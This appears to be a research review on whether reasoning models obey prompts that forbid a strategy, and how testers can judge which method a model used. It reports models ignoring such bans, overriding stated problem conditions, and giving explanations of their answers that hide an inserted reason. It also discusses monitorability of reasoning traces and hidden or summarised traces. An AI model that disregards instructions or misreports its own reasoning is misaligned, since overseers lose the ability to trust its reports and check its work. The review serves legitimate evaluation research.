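Gemini's lowest setting is "minimal", so its thinking was never fully off. The researchers could use the prefilled setting only with the Qwen models and DeepSeek.

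The questions came from two yes-or-no tests, two multiple-choice tests covering many academic subjects (MMLU and MMLU-Pro), and two sets of open-ended mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH). The table shows how often replies contained explicit inference.

| Kind of answer | Thinking off | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62.0% |

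With thinking turned off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still showed explicit inference in 99.9% of its open-ended replies. Lei and colleagues call this persistence "thinking inertia" and find that it grows as the range of possible answers widens. They got similar figures when they used Claude Opus 4.8 as a second judge.

The averages combine very different results from individual models. On humanities questions from MMLU with thinking off, Qwen3-32B showed inference in 4% of replies and DeepSeek in 83%.

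The tests in the table also differ in subject. Both open-ended tests are mathematics, while the yes-or-no tests mostly call for general knowledge or for reading a passage. The pattern could therefore be partly due to whether a question needs calculation. Results on MMLU support this, because they differ by subject even though every question has four options. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B replied with only the answer on 99.7% of the philosophy questions, but on none of the high school mathematics questions.

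### What obeying costs

On open-ended problems, the strict instruction raised the average share of answer-only replies from near zero to about 40% across the five models whose thinking could be turned off completely. Average accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. But these averages don't describe any of the five models well. The table shows each model's answer-only rate under the strict instruction, and how its accuracy changed from the setting where thinking was only turned off.

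| Model | GSM8K, answer only | GSM8K, change in accuracy | MATH, answer only | MATH, change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | −22.7 | 99.8% | −28.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.8% | −25.1 | 60.9% | −16.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.2% | −49.0 | 26.8% | −6.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | +0.1 | 2.0% | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.5% | +0.9 | 1.2% | −1.8 |

When told to answer without reasoning step by step, GPT-5.4 almost always did so and lost a lot of accuracy, while Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B hardly ever did and lost almost none. If the whole loss came from answer-only replies, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek got 23 to 29 fewer answers right per hundred such replies. A tester who looked only at scores might conclude that Qwen3-235B doesn't need written reasoning, when it had kept reasoning in writing.

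Model size doesn't explain which models followed the instructions, since the smallest and largest Qwen models behaved alike. The soft instruction sometimes had a stronger effect than the strict one. On MATH, Qwen3-4B scored 69.1% with thinking off, 69.6% with the strict instruction, and 57.9% with the soft one. The other two Qwen models also scored lower on MATH with the soft instruction than with the strict one. Perhaps these models treat a worked solution as an explanation, which the soft instruction forbids, but not as "reasoning".

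Prefilling the start of the answer looks like a more forceful method, because the model has to continue from words it didn't generate. Average accuracy on open-ended problems fell from 83.8% with thinking off to 32.8% with prefilling. But this drop doesn't measure how well the models do without reasoning. The researchers scored only the first answer, even when the model corrected itself later, and Qwen3-4B reasoned after its first answer in 98.9% of these replies. DeepSeek's first answer was unusable in about a third of all its prefilled replies, often because the model left it blank. Another model calculated inside the answer space, writing "170 + 23 - 20 - 13 = 160".

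When the researchers put the same opening words in the user's message instead, the models mostly behaved as they had with thinking turned off.

### The same question with candidate answers

Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions with numerical answers as yes-or-no and open-ended questions, to separate the effect of the kind of answer from that of the subject. One question asks for the area of a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide and has a diagonal of 5√5. If the width is w, then w² + (2w)² = 125, so w is 5 and the area is 50. The multiple-choice form offers 2500, 2, 50 and 25. The yes-or-no form asks whether 50 is correct, and the open-ended form just asks for the area.

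The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B. All but the last column are with thinking off and no further instruction.

| Form | Answer only | Explicit inference | Accuracy | Accuracy, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 62.5% | 36.9% | 78.9% | 69.6% |
| Multiple choice | 10.5% | 87.0% | 77.8% | 52.9% |
| Open-ended | 0.0% | 90.1% | 52.6% | 40.4% |

Lei and colleagues conclude that showing candidate answers makes it easier for a model to answer directly. The yes-or-no form clearly had this effect on this model. The effect was much weaker in Qwen3-4B, whose answer-only rate rose only from 3.7% with multiple choice to 12.1% with yes or no. Qwen3-32B reasoned almost as often with a list of options as without one.

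The accuracy figures are harder to compare across question forms, because a guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question and far less often on the others. On the multiple-choice questions alone, the strict instruction lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 25 points, compared with only 2 points on MMLU as a whole and 11 on MMLU-Pro. So the ban can greatly reduce accuracy even when the model sees the answer options, if the question requires a calculation. The effect looks small on MMLU because many of its questions mainly require the model to recall a fact.

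### When skipping the trace seemed to work

An earlier study seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) used R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which normally writes a long trace and then a solution. In their method, called NoThinking, they filled in the trace themselves with a sentence saying that the thinking was finished, then let the model continue from there.

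Their main measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k replies to a problem is right. If a model produces n replies to a problem and c of them are correct, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. The researchers average this over all the problems. A large k is very forgiving. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in ten has a 99.9% chance of solving it at least once in 64 independent attempts.

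With a single attempt, NoThinking did worse than full reasoning on most of the tests, but about as well on formal theorem proving. At the largest values of k, from 16 to 64, it matched full reasoning on every test while using a fifth to a half of the tokens. It also did better when both methods had a small token budget. With about 700 tokens per problem on AMC 2023, another mathematics competition, NoThinking scored 51.3% and full reasoning 28.9%. But a limit that low often cuts full reasoning off partway and forces the model to answer at once, so the comparison favours the method that reaches a solution sooner.

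These results don't conflict with those of Lei and colleagues, because NoThinking removes the trace but leaves the written solution. In one example, the task is to find xy, given that x and y are both greater than 1 and that logₓ(yˣ) and log_y(x⁴ʸ) both equal 10. The model, prompted to answer "directly without any thinking process", still rewrites the equations as logₓ(y) = 10/x and log_y(x) = 5/(2y). Since these logarithms are reciprocals, 10/x = 2y/5, so xy = 25. Lei and colleagues would count this reply as explicit inference.

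The 373-token reply is still very different from the reply with full reasoning, which took 6,099 tokens. In the longer reply, the model spent much of the trace trying one value after another for an unknown it didn't need to find. Skipping the trace in this example changed the strategy from a long numerical search to a short derivation. But the researchers made the model skip it by writing part of its output, which is a stronger intervention than an instruction.

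Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When to Continue Thinking*, used the same kind of prefix and found that models sometimes also returned to the longer, exploratory style of reasoning in their answers. This happened in 42.6% of replies on AIME 2024, the hardest of the four tests the paper used, and in 9.4% on MATH500, the easiest.

Over 256 attempts per problem, the models solved 86.4% of problems with full reasoning and 85.0% with the prefix. When the researchers excluded replies that had resumed reasoning, the score with the prefix fell to 75.0%. Some of the good performance "without thinking" therefore came from replies in which the models reasoned anyway. The drop probably overstates this effect, because excluding replies also left fewer attempts at each problem, especially on the hard tests.

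*&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (2026) reports similar behaviour when software cuts a reasoning trace short by inserting the marker that normally ends it. The model often continues with text that reads like reasoning, including corrections of its own work, and later writes a second end marker.

It is also uncertain how far the NoThinking result applies to other models. The model in that study had learned to reason by imitating another model's reasoning traces. According to a survey by Zhu and Li (2025), *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, models trained this way consistently follow instructions to keep their reasoning short. Models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results on practice problems, often reason even when prompted to skip to the answer.

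### Visible text and hidden computation

Lei and colleagues make claims only about visible text. A model also computes in its internal layers before it produces each token, so it may work through a problem even when its reply contains only an answer. Under the strict instruction, Qwen3-32B got 44.4% of GSM8K problems right, and 93.2% of its replies contained only an answer. It must therefore have solved at least 37% of the problems without writing any steps. These word problems usually take several steps, so the model either did some of the work internally or remembered answers from its training, which is possible because the test has been public since 2021.

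A written step also may not be what produced the answer. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a case in which a tool for reading a model's internal activity found the answer "Canberra" while the model was still processing the question, before it had written any reasoning.

GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek became much less accurate without the written steps, which suggests that the steps often matter. If the models could do all the same work internally, their accuracy would not have dropped.

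A model told to give only the answer to a maze could follow that instruction and still work out the route one move at a time as it writes. In a 30-move route, each move the model writes becomes part of the input from which it produces the next.

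## Why do models go back to their usual strategy?

Claude Sonnet searched a maze step by step even though the prompt forbade it, and Qwen3-235B wrote out its working even though the prompt asked for only the answer. A model may do this because it has no other method that works. For example, it may be unable to use visual strategies. But that can't be the whole explanation, because models also ignore instructions that seem to need no special ability, such as an order to reason in capital letters.

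Researchers have proposed four other explanations. Instructions may affect a model's reply more than its reasoning. An instruction at the start may lose influence as the reasoning gets longer. A familiar-looking problem may trigger the familiar solution. The first few words of the reasoning may commit the model to a strategy. Several of these could be true at once. Most of the evidence concerns instructions about style or length, or changes to a problem's conditions, so it applies only indirectly to forbidden strategies.

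### Less control over the trace than over the reply

Kwon and colleagues paired 300 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, with their six kinds of style instruction and gave them to six open models with 14 to 671 billion parameters. The instruction applied to the reasoning trace in one condition and to the main response in the other. On average, the models complied 15.6% of the time in the trace and 57.3% in the response. For Qwen3-235B, the figures were 25.0% and 78.7%.

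These two conditions are similar, because in the response condition the prompt told the model to write out its reasoning in the main response and apply the rule there. So the models can follow rules about their reasoning fairly well in the response, but much less well in the trace. This is possibly because a model has usually solved the problem by the time it writes its response, and only has to present the solution.

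Compliance varied greatly between instructions. No model ever wrote its trace in capitals or in the structured data format, but DeepSeek-R1 used the requested language every time. Some compliance was accidental, since 14 of the 52 language instructions asked for English, which the models would probably have used anyway. The researchers also chose word limits that GPT-OSS-120B already met 20% of the time without any instruction.

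Training can improve compliance in the trace. The researchers took traces from GPT-OSS-20B, rewrote them to obey the instructions, and trained the model on 238 examples. Its compliance rose from 11% to 27%, while its accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. With 715 more examples, compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%. This suggests that the weakness comes partly from training. Kwon and colleagues point out that developers reward reasoning models for right answers and pay little attention to how the traces look.

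If the same gap exists for strategies, a ban could change the reply without changing the method. A model can restyle a solution after finding it, but to use another method it has to solve the problem again. o3 may have only restyled its solutions when it wrote up brainteasers with less brute force. But instructions about strategy may affect a model's reasoning more than instructions about style do. In the Paris team's study of logic puzzles, naming a strategy often changed the method the models used.

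This explanation could apply to GPT-5.4's maze results, since its trace was hidden. It doesn't fit Sonnet, which did no separate reasoning and broke the ban in its reply.

### Instructions that fade as the reasoning grows

By the time a model finishes reasoning, an instruction at the start of the prompt may be thousands of tokens back. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, tested whether this distance matters with 420 mathematics problems. Each problem came with one to three rules for the reply, such as using exactly three bullet points or ending with a set phrase, and a program checked whether the model followed them. The best of 23 models, Qwen3-14B, followed every rule on 50.7% of the problems.

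The researchers found that, in three models' outputs, compliance fell as the reasoning got longer. This alone doesn't show that length caused the drop, because harder problems lead to longer reasoning and may lower compliance for other reasons. Kwon and colleagues found that models followed instructions less often on the question sets where they got fewer answers right, even after an adjustment for reasoning length.

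Fu and colleagues therefore made the reasoning longer without changing the problem. Each time a small model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, was about to stop reasoning, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. Its compliance on school-level problems fell steadily as they raised the number of extensions from two to eight. This is better evidence that longer reasoning reduces compliance, although the repeated interruptions may also reduce it.

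They also tried repeating the rules at the end of the reasoning, just before the model wrote its reply. The share of problems on which Qwen3-32B obeyed every rule rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but the share it solved correctly fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The smaller R1-Distill model showed the same trade-off. We would expect the gain in compliance if instructions have less effect the further they are from the reply, but it could also come from the emphasis of repeating the rules.

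Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, looked for the weakening inside the model. Each time a language model produces a token, it gives every earlier token a weight, called attention, that affects how much the model draws on that token. The weights add up to 1. The researchers measured the average weight on the words that state the user's rules:

attention to the rules = (1 / |C|) × Σ aⱼ, summed over every token j in C

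Here C is the set of tokens that state the rules, |C| is its size, and aⱼ is the weight on token j. They averaged this over all the tokens in the model's answer, separately for when it answered directly and when it reasoned first.

Attention to the rules was usually lower after reasoning. Part of that drop is expected, because attention is divided among more tokens as the text grows. If a model spread its attention evenly over a 100-token prompt, each token would get 1/100. After 400 tokens of reasoning, each would get 1/500, even if the rules mattered as much as before relative to the other tokens. In one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the drop was larger on average when reasoning had made compliance worse than when it had made it better. This correlation is more informative than the drop alone, but it doesn't show that lower attention caused the worse compliance.

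The effect on compliance also depended on whether models reasoned because of a prompt or because of their training. Asking models to reason step by step lowered compliance in 13 of 14 models on a set of simple rules, and in every model on a set of complex ones. Llama-3-8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0% on the simple rules. But trained reasoning made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% on the simple rules with its reasoning off and 90.2% with it on, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%, compared with 85.2% for the related non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3.

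Li and colleagues also found no meaningful link between the length of the reasoning and compliance, which counts against the idea that distance is the main problem. Their reading of more than 1,500 examples suggests that the content of the reasoning matters. Some models planned what to write about and neglected a simple rule such as a word limit. Others added something helpful that broke a rule, such as an English translation in a reply that had to be entirely in another language. Reasoning helped in other cases, such as when the reply had to include the letter q six times.

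Sonnet broke the maze ban in the opening lines of its reply, which is evidence against fading as the main reason models return to a forbidden strategy. Fading should make models obey at first and lapse later. It better explains a trace that starts by describing the picture and gradually turns into a list of cells.

### Familiar problems and familiar solutions

A model may also return to its usual strategy because the problem resembles one it has seen many times. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, tested this by changing well-known problems so that the usual solution no longer worked. In Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, for example, each pair of rabbits keeps breeding, and the task is to find how many pairs there will be after a number of months. In the modified version the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so the number never changes. A reasoning model concluded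 that the infertility must be temporary and went back to the Fibonacci sequence.

Another puzzle included an explicit statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, a classic exercise in moving discs between pegs. The model treated that statement as a typo and used the Tower of Hanoi solution. Of their examples, this is the closest to a model disobeying a prompt that forbids a strategy.

The full set, ReasoningTrap, has 84 mathematics problems and 80 puzzles. To make the mathematics problems, the researchers had a language model write five variants of each of 220 existing problems. A second model and a human expert then removed variants that were contradictory or unsolvable, or that had the same answer as the original, leaving 84 of the 1,100.

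To measure how far a model slips into the familiar solution, they split its reasoning into paragraphs and compared each one with two reference texts, a solution to the original problem and a solution to the modified one. The contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs that are closer to the original solution:

contamination ratio = (1/p) × Σ 1[sim(rᵢ, original) > sim(rᵢ, modified)]

Here p is the number of paragraphs, rᵢ is the i-th paragraph, and "sim" is the cosine similarity between the vectors for two texts. The expression 1[...] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If 12 of 20 paragraphs are closer to the original solution, the ratio is 0.6.

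Accuracy hardly changed with contamination up to about 40% but dropped sharply beyond that. In the reasoning models, contamination tended to rise as the reasoning went on. The measure is rough, because a paragraph that mentions the familiar solution only to reject it could count as contaminated.

A wrong answer could also mean that the model misread the new condition. To allow for this, a judge model read the first 15 paragraphs of the reasoning and decided whether they reflected the condition. The researchers then calculated accuracy only for the runs that passed:

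corrected accuracy = correct runs that understood the condition / all runs that understood the condition

If a model understood the condition in eight runs out of ten and got four of those eight right, its corrected accuracy would be 50%.

The table compares ordinary models with reasoning models, or the same model with its thinking mode off and on. Each cell gives the corrected accuracy in per cent, with the researchers' margins of error, for the ordinary version first and the reasoning version second.

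| Ordinary / reasoning version | Modified AIME problems | Modified MATH500 problems | Modified puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B | 59 ± 8 / 49 ± 7 | 56 ± 6 / 48 ± 6 | 41 ± 4 / 39 ± 4 |
| Qwen3-32B, off / on | 45 ± 7 / 33 ± 7 | 51 ± 6 / 35 ± 6 | 74 ± 3 / 38 ± 3 |
| Qwen3-235B, off / on | 46 ± 7 / 24 ± 5 | 55 ± 6 / 27 ± 5 | 74 ± 3 / 38 ± 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 55 ± 8 / 49 ± 8 | 61 ± 6 / 49 ± 6 | 66 ± 4 / 52 ± 4 |
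| ChatGPT-4o / o3-mini | 38 ± 7 / 37 ± 7 | 43 ± 6 / 50 ± 6 | 64 ± 4 / 59 ± 5 |
| ChatGPT-4o / o4-mini | 38 ± 7 / 31 ± 7 | 43 ± 6 / 39 ± 6 | 64 ± 4 / 56 ± 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, off / on | 59 ± 7 / 50 ± 8 | 57 ± 6 / 56 ± 6 | 70 ± 4 / 69 ± 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, off / on | 58 ± 8 / 57 ± 8 | 42 ± 6 / 40 ± 6 | 80 ± 4 / 66 ± 5 |

The reasoning version did worse in 23 of the 24 comparisons, but the ranges overlap in 17 of them. Overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, especially when both versions answer the same questions, but it makes each of those 17 comparisons weak evidence on its own.

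The Qwen3 results are much clearer. Turning on thinking cut Qwen3-235B's corrected accuracy on the puzzles from 74% to 38%, even though the model understood the new condition more often (97% of runs, up from 86%). Gemini 2.5 Flash scored almost the same on the puzzles with thinking on or off. So reasoning doesn't always make a model fall back on familiar solutions, and the difference may come from how each company trains its models.

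It can be reasonable for a model to override a strange condition, since users make mistakes. Jang and colleagues therefore tried three hints with Qwen3-32B, such as telling it that the problem contained no typos and that it must follow the instructions. The best hint raised the model's corrected accuracy from 33% to 45% on the modified AIME problems and from 35% to 47% on the modified MATH500 problems. Without a hint, it scored 75% and 88% on the original versions. Suspecting a mistake therefore seems to be only part of why the model overrides conditions, though the modified problems may also be harder.

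Cutting the reasoning off after 2,000 tokens helped more, raising Qwen3-32B's score on the modified AIME problems to 54%, but it lowered the score on the original problems from 75% to 31%. The gain on the modified problems fits the finding that contamination grows during the reasoning. It suggests that long reasoning can give a model more chances to return to a familiar solution, as well as taking it further from the instruction.

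The mazes in MazeBench are new, but finding a route through a grid is a textbook exercise for search algorithms. A picture of a square grid may be enough to make a model use one. The habit seems strong, since leading models often tried to use square-grid coordinates even on Hu and colleagues' circular puzzles. This explanation would be weaker if models broke the same ban just as often on problems that don't resemble anything well known.

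### The first words of the reasoning

Reasoning models often start their traces in almost the same way. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) measured the probability two models gave each possible first token. Without instructions about how to reason, "Okay" had a probability of 99.89% in Qwen3-32B and 99.52% in OLMo-3.1-32B. With instructions such as reasoning in Spanish or in capitals, the probabilities were still 99.40% and 98.48%.

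The instructions made openings that would comply with them more likely in every combination of model and instruction the researchers checked, but the average probability of such an opening stayed below 0.25%. This counts against the idea that instructions have no effect at all on the reasoning, though the effect was too weak to displace the usual opening.

The finding also changes how to read the low scores in Kwon and colleagues' tests. A trace that begins with "Okay," breaks both a rule against commas and a rule to use only capitals. DeepSeek-R1 breaks both rules in the researchers' example by beginning with "Hmm," instead. A model could follow such a rule perfectly from the second sentence on and still fail. Van Deventer and colleagues studied four instructions that a model can break with a single word, and found that about 98% of failed responses broke them with the first word.

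Changing the opening raised compliance, though less for instructions to avoid something. Following such instructions may also be a partly separate ability. Across twelve models, those that were better at adding or restyling text tended to be slightly worse at leaving out a given word or avoiding the first person. This result is tentative because only two tasks tested avoidance, but it matters for prompts that forbid a reasoning strategy, since they also tell a model to avoid something.

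Starting with "Okay" doesn't itself break a ban on search, but it may lead a model back to search. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a model's opening words can influence the method that follows. The R1-Distill models in the study had learned from a mixture of direct solutions and solutions that check and revise earlier steps. When their reasoning began with "Okay" or "Alright", they consistently wrote longer solutions with more backtracking. Other openings, such as "To", could lead to a short, direct solution.

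The models' default strategy often suited the question poorly. They tended to reason at length when asked for the capital of a country, although they did better with a short, direct approach. When asked for 6 + 3 in base 7, which is 12, they tended to work straight through without backtracking, but backtracking improved their results on such sums by up to 60%. Backtracking is also part of serial search, so an opening that encourages it could plausibly push a model towards searching. The researchers didn't test this on mazes or with a prompt that forbids a strategy.

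They trace these early commitments to what they call forks in the training data, where a solution takes one of several possible paths without giving a reason. A shortened version of one of their problems defines four variables:

a = 10, b = a + 5, c = a + 3, d = c + 2

The task is to find d, which is 15. A solver who starts from a can calculate either b or c next, but only c leads to d. A worked solution that goes straight to c doesn't show how the solver knew to ignore b. A solver who works backwards from d doesn't have to make this choice, because d depends on c, and c depends on a.

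The researchers trained two small models on problems like this. When trained on solutions that worked forwards, the models became very confident at the fork, whether they chose the right branch or the wrong one. As training continued, they solved more problems on a single attempt but fewer when given many attempts, because they kept choosing the same branch. This didn't happen with solutions that worked backwards, or with forward solutions that gave a short reason for the choice, so the missing reason seems to be the cause.

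In a similar experiment on the choice of strategy, researchers trained models on school mathematics problems, with half of the solutions in words and half in code. The models relied increasingly on one method for any given problem when each training problem came with only one kind of solution, but kept using both methods when each came with both kinds.

The models could still use the methods they had neglected. When Nguyen and colleagues made the models start from a wider range of first words, the models again solved more problems over repeated attempts. A default strategy can therefore hide other strategies that a model has learned.

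These experiments show how an early choice can determine which method a model uses, but they don't fully explain why the model makes that choice. Sonnet's plan to map the maze may have committed it to listing "Row 0", "Row 1" and so on. It may have made that plan because the grid looked familiar.

Some newer models rely less on one opening. GLM-5.2 began 77.7% of its traces with the same two words when it had no instructions, but only 30.0% when it had them. Its average compliance in Van Deventer and colleagues' tests was 50.0%, compared with 7.8% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for OLMo. These results fit the idea that a fixed opening reduces compliance, but GLM-5.2 is also far larger and may follow instructions better for other reasons. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute also finds that newer models are better at controlling their visible reasoning.

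### When obeying one instruction means breaking another

A model may also break a ban because it conflicts with another instruction in the prompt. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* tested which instruction models drop in such cases by giving 15 models 444 prompts whose instructions can't all be followed. One kind of prompt asks for a text that includes the word "telephone" but never uses the letter e.

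In conflicts of that kind, the models included the required words 73% to 100% of the time and avoided the letter at most 7% of the time. But when a prompt both forbade digits and asked for numbers written in digits, the models obeyed the ban 84% to 91% of the time and almost never supplied the numbers. The study's explanation is that models favour a concrete demand over an abstract rule of avoidance, but also leave things out more easily than they put them in. These two tendencies can conflict, so they don't give a general rule for predicting whether a model will obey a ban.

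Another prompt forbade the letter r and asked the model to put animals with an r in their names, such as a rabbit and a raven, in the right order. The models got the order right 33% of the time and avoided the letter 7% of the time. The study suggests that a model keeps following the instruction that took more work to satisfy. But this comparison used only three versions of the prompt. When a prompt contained many instructions that couldn't all be met, the models instead tended to drop those that needed constant attention, such as an exact word count.

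The maze prompt may create a similar conflict. It requires an exact list of moves and forbids a method that the model has to avoid the whole time it works. If a model can find the moves only by searching, it can't both give them and obey the ban. The results for required words and animal names suggest that it would give the moves and break the ban, as Sonnet did. However, the prompts in those tests set rules only for the finished text, and models may treat a rule about their method differently.

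## How can a tester tell which strategy a model used?

Most of the evidence about forbidden strategies depends on someone judging which strategy a model used. That was easy when Claude Sonnet wrote "Row 0" and "Row 1" after a prompt had forbidden rows and columns. It is harder when the written reasoning mixes several methods or when the provider hides it. The written steps also may not be the ones that produced the answer.

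### Labelling the working

A person can read each trace and label the strategy. Rodríguez Salgado read the maze outputs this way but gives no written rules for what counts as a search, so another reader can't check the labels. A rubric supplies such rules. With a rubric for mazes, a reader might check whether the trace copies the picture cell by cell, tries cells that are not on the final route, or returns to an earlier fork. These should be separate checks, because a model can do one without the others.

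A rubric can distinguish strategies only if they leave different records, and in the small maze near the start of this report they sometimes don't. *Library of Layers (LoL)* (2026), which trains a model to solve mazes by named strategies, avoids this problem by using mazes where depth-first search has to back up at least once and breadth-first search has to visit at least three cells off the route. Each maze is an 8 × 8 grid without loops, and its solution covers at least 12 cells.

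The records then look quite different. One breadth-first record begins r1c1, r1c2, r2c1, r1c3 (r1c2 means row 1, column 2), jumping between branches. A depth-first record goes through r1c1, r1c2, r1c3 and r1c4, then back through r1c3 and r1c2. A search from both ends alternates between cells near the start and cells near the goal. However, these are training examples in a fixed format, and a model's own prose is rarely as orderly.

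To find out whether a rubric is clear, two people can label the same traces separately. Their raw agreement can be misleading if one label is very common, so researchers often report kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of traces on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each rater labels 90 of 100 traces as search, and they agree on 90 of the 100. Chance alone would give 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44. This is much weaker agreement than 90% suggests. The raters would agree on only five of the 15 traces that at least one of them labeled as having no search.

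### Using a model as the judge

Reading thousands of traces by hand is slow, so many researchers have a language model apply the rubric. Van Deventer and colleagues used such judges to test whether reasoning traces reveal useful information. In one test, the judge had to identify the theorems a model applied. It saw the trace and some information about the task, but not the final answer. Hiding the answer is sensible for strategy labels too, since a judge that sees a correct answer might assume that the model used a suitable method.

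The tests come from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study that scores a judge by multiplying two rates. The true positive rate is the share of traces with some property that the judge flags, and the true negative rate is the share of traces without it that the judge doesn't flag. Suppose 90 of 100 traces contain a search. A judge that labels every trace as search is right 90% of the time, but it couldn't detect a model that obeyed a ban on search, and it scores 1 × 0 = 0. A judge that correctly labels 81 of the 90 search traces and eight of the other ten could detect such a model, and it scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, even though it is right only 89% of the time.

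Using one of the tested models as the judge is a problem, and the study of brute force on brainteasers did this with o3. A model may miss shortcuts in its own work that it would detect in another model's, because the writing style is its own. If o3 missed them equally often under both prompts, this would distort the comparison between models more than the comparison between prompts. But the ban may have changed how o3 wrote, and therefore how much brute force it missed as a judge.

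A second judge model from another company helps, and Lei and colleagues used one when they measured explicit inference. The two judges can still make the same mistakes, so the tester also needs a sample of human labels. The tester should report agreement with those labels separately for each model and prompt, because overall agreement can be high even when agreement is poor on the one model whose behaviour changed.

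### When the trace is hidden or summarised

No judge can label reasoning that a provider withholds. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares how much of their models' reasoning providers disclosed in May 2026. Google, for example, displayed the thinking process in one of its consoles. The comparison lists full text as an option for Anthropic's models, although Anthropic's guide describes only summaries. Testers therefore need to check whether they have the full reasoning or a summary before they label it.

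A summary is better evidence that a model searched than that it didn't. If the summary describes several routes and a return to an earlier fork, the model probably did search. If it describes only the successful route, the model may have seen that route without searching, or the summariser may have left out the failed attempts. A polished solution in the final reply leaves the same doubt. This is a serious weakness in a test of whether a model obeyed a ban on searching, because the omitted attempts are the evidence of a violation.

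### Does the written working produce the answer?

Even a complete trace may not describe how the model reached its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the sum, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method taught in school.

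Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes this work in plain language. The model explained its method only after answering, so the example is stronger evidence against asking a model how it solved a problem than against reading a trace it wrote while solving it. Internal tracing can reveal such a mismatch, but it requires access to the model's internals and hours of expert work even for a short prompt. A tester outside the company couldn't use it on hundreds of Claude's mazes.

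Models may also do more of their reasoning without writing it down as they improve. The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that better pretraining improves models' ability to reason without written steps.

A tester can learn whether the text of a reasoning trace matters by changing it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They chose 50 questions whose answers almost always included a particular item (Einstein, for example, in the list of scientists). They then inserted into the trace a thought, written as if it were the model's own, that it should leave that item out.

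Some insertions gave an extreme reason, such as hatred of humans, and others a plausible one, such as that propagandists had misused Einstein's name. Each model answered every question 100 times with each kind of insertion and 100 times with none. The researchers then asked the model why the item was missing. An answer counted as disclosure only if it stated the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own. A model labeled the answers, and the researchers report that its labels agreed closely with people's.

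| Model | Item in list, no insertion | Item in list, extreme reason | Item in list, plausible reason | Disclosed extreme reason | Disclosed plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The insertions changed most answers, but the models seldom disclosed the extreme reason and instead gave explanations such as wanting a range of scientific fields. The results were more mixed for plausible reasons, which Qwen3-235B usually disclosed.

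Some of the disclosure rates may also be too low. The paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers asked the follow-up question only when the item was missing or after every insertion. If they asked it every time, some replies had nothing to disclose because the model had kept the item in its list. DeepSeek-R1 left the item out of only 56.4% of its lists after a plausible reason, so its disclosure rate among those lists could be as high as 63%. The same correction raises its rate for extreme reasons only to 7%.

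These results show that text in a trace can affect an answer, but not that a model's own reasoning usually does, because the inserted sentence was close to an order. Listing scientists also involves much less work than finding a route. Still, the results give testers another reason not to rely on a model's later account of its method.

In other cases the written steps seem to matter less. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined 71 cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same factual question under two conditions. The steps were usually very similar, and only the final explanation of where the answer came from changed. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning became significantly less similar when its answer changed. A reader would often be unable to tell from the shared steps alone which answer they led to.

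*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes two further tests, each run on 50 correct replies for every combination of model and question set. One replaces the reasoning with an ellipsis, and the other inserts a mistake that implies the opposite answer. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need that reasoning.

A tester could adapt the second test to find out whether a model uses the grid it has copied from a picture. In the small maze near the start of this report, the only route from S to G passes through D. After the model copies the maze, the tester could change D to a wall in the copy and let the model continue. The model should report that there is no route if it relies on the copy, but should still answer right, right, down, right, down, down if it follows the picture.

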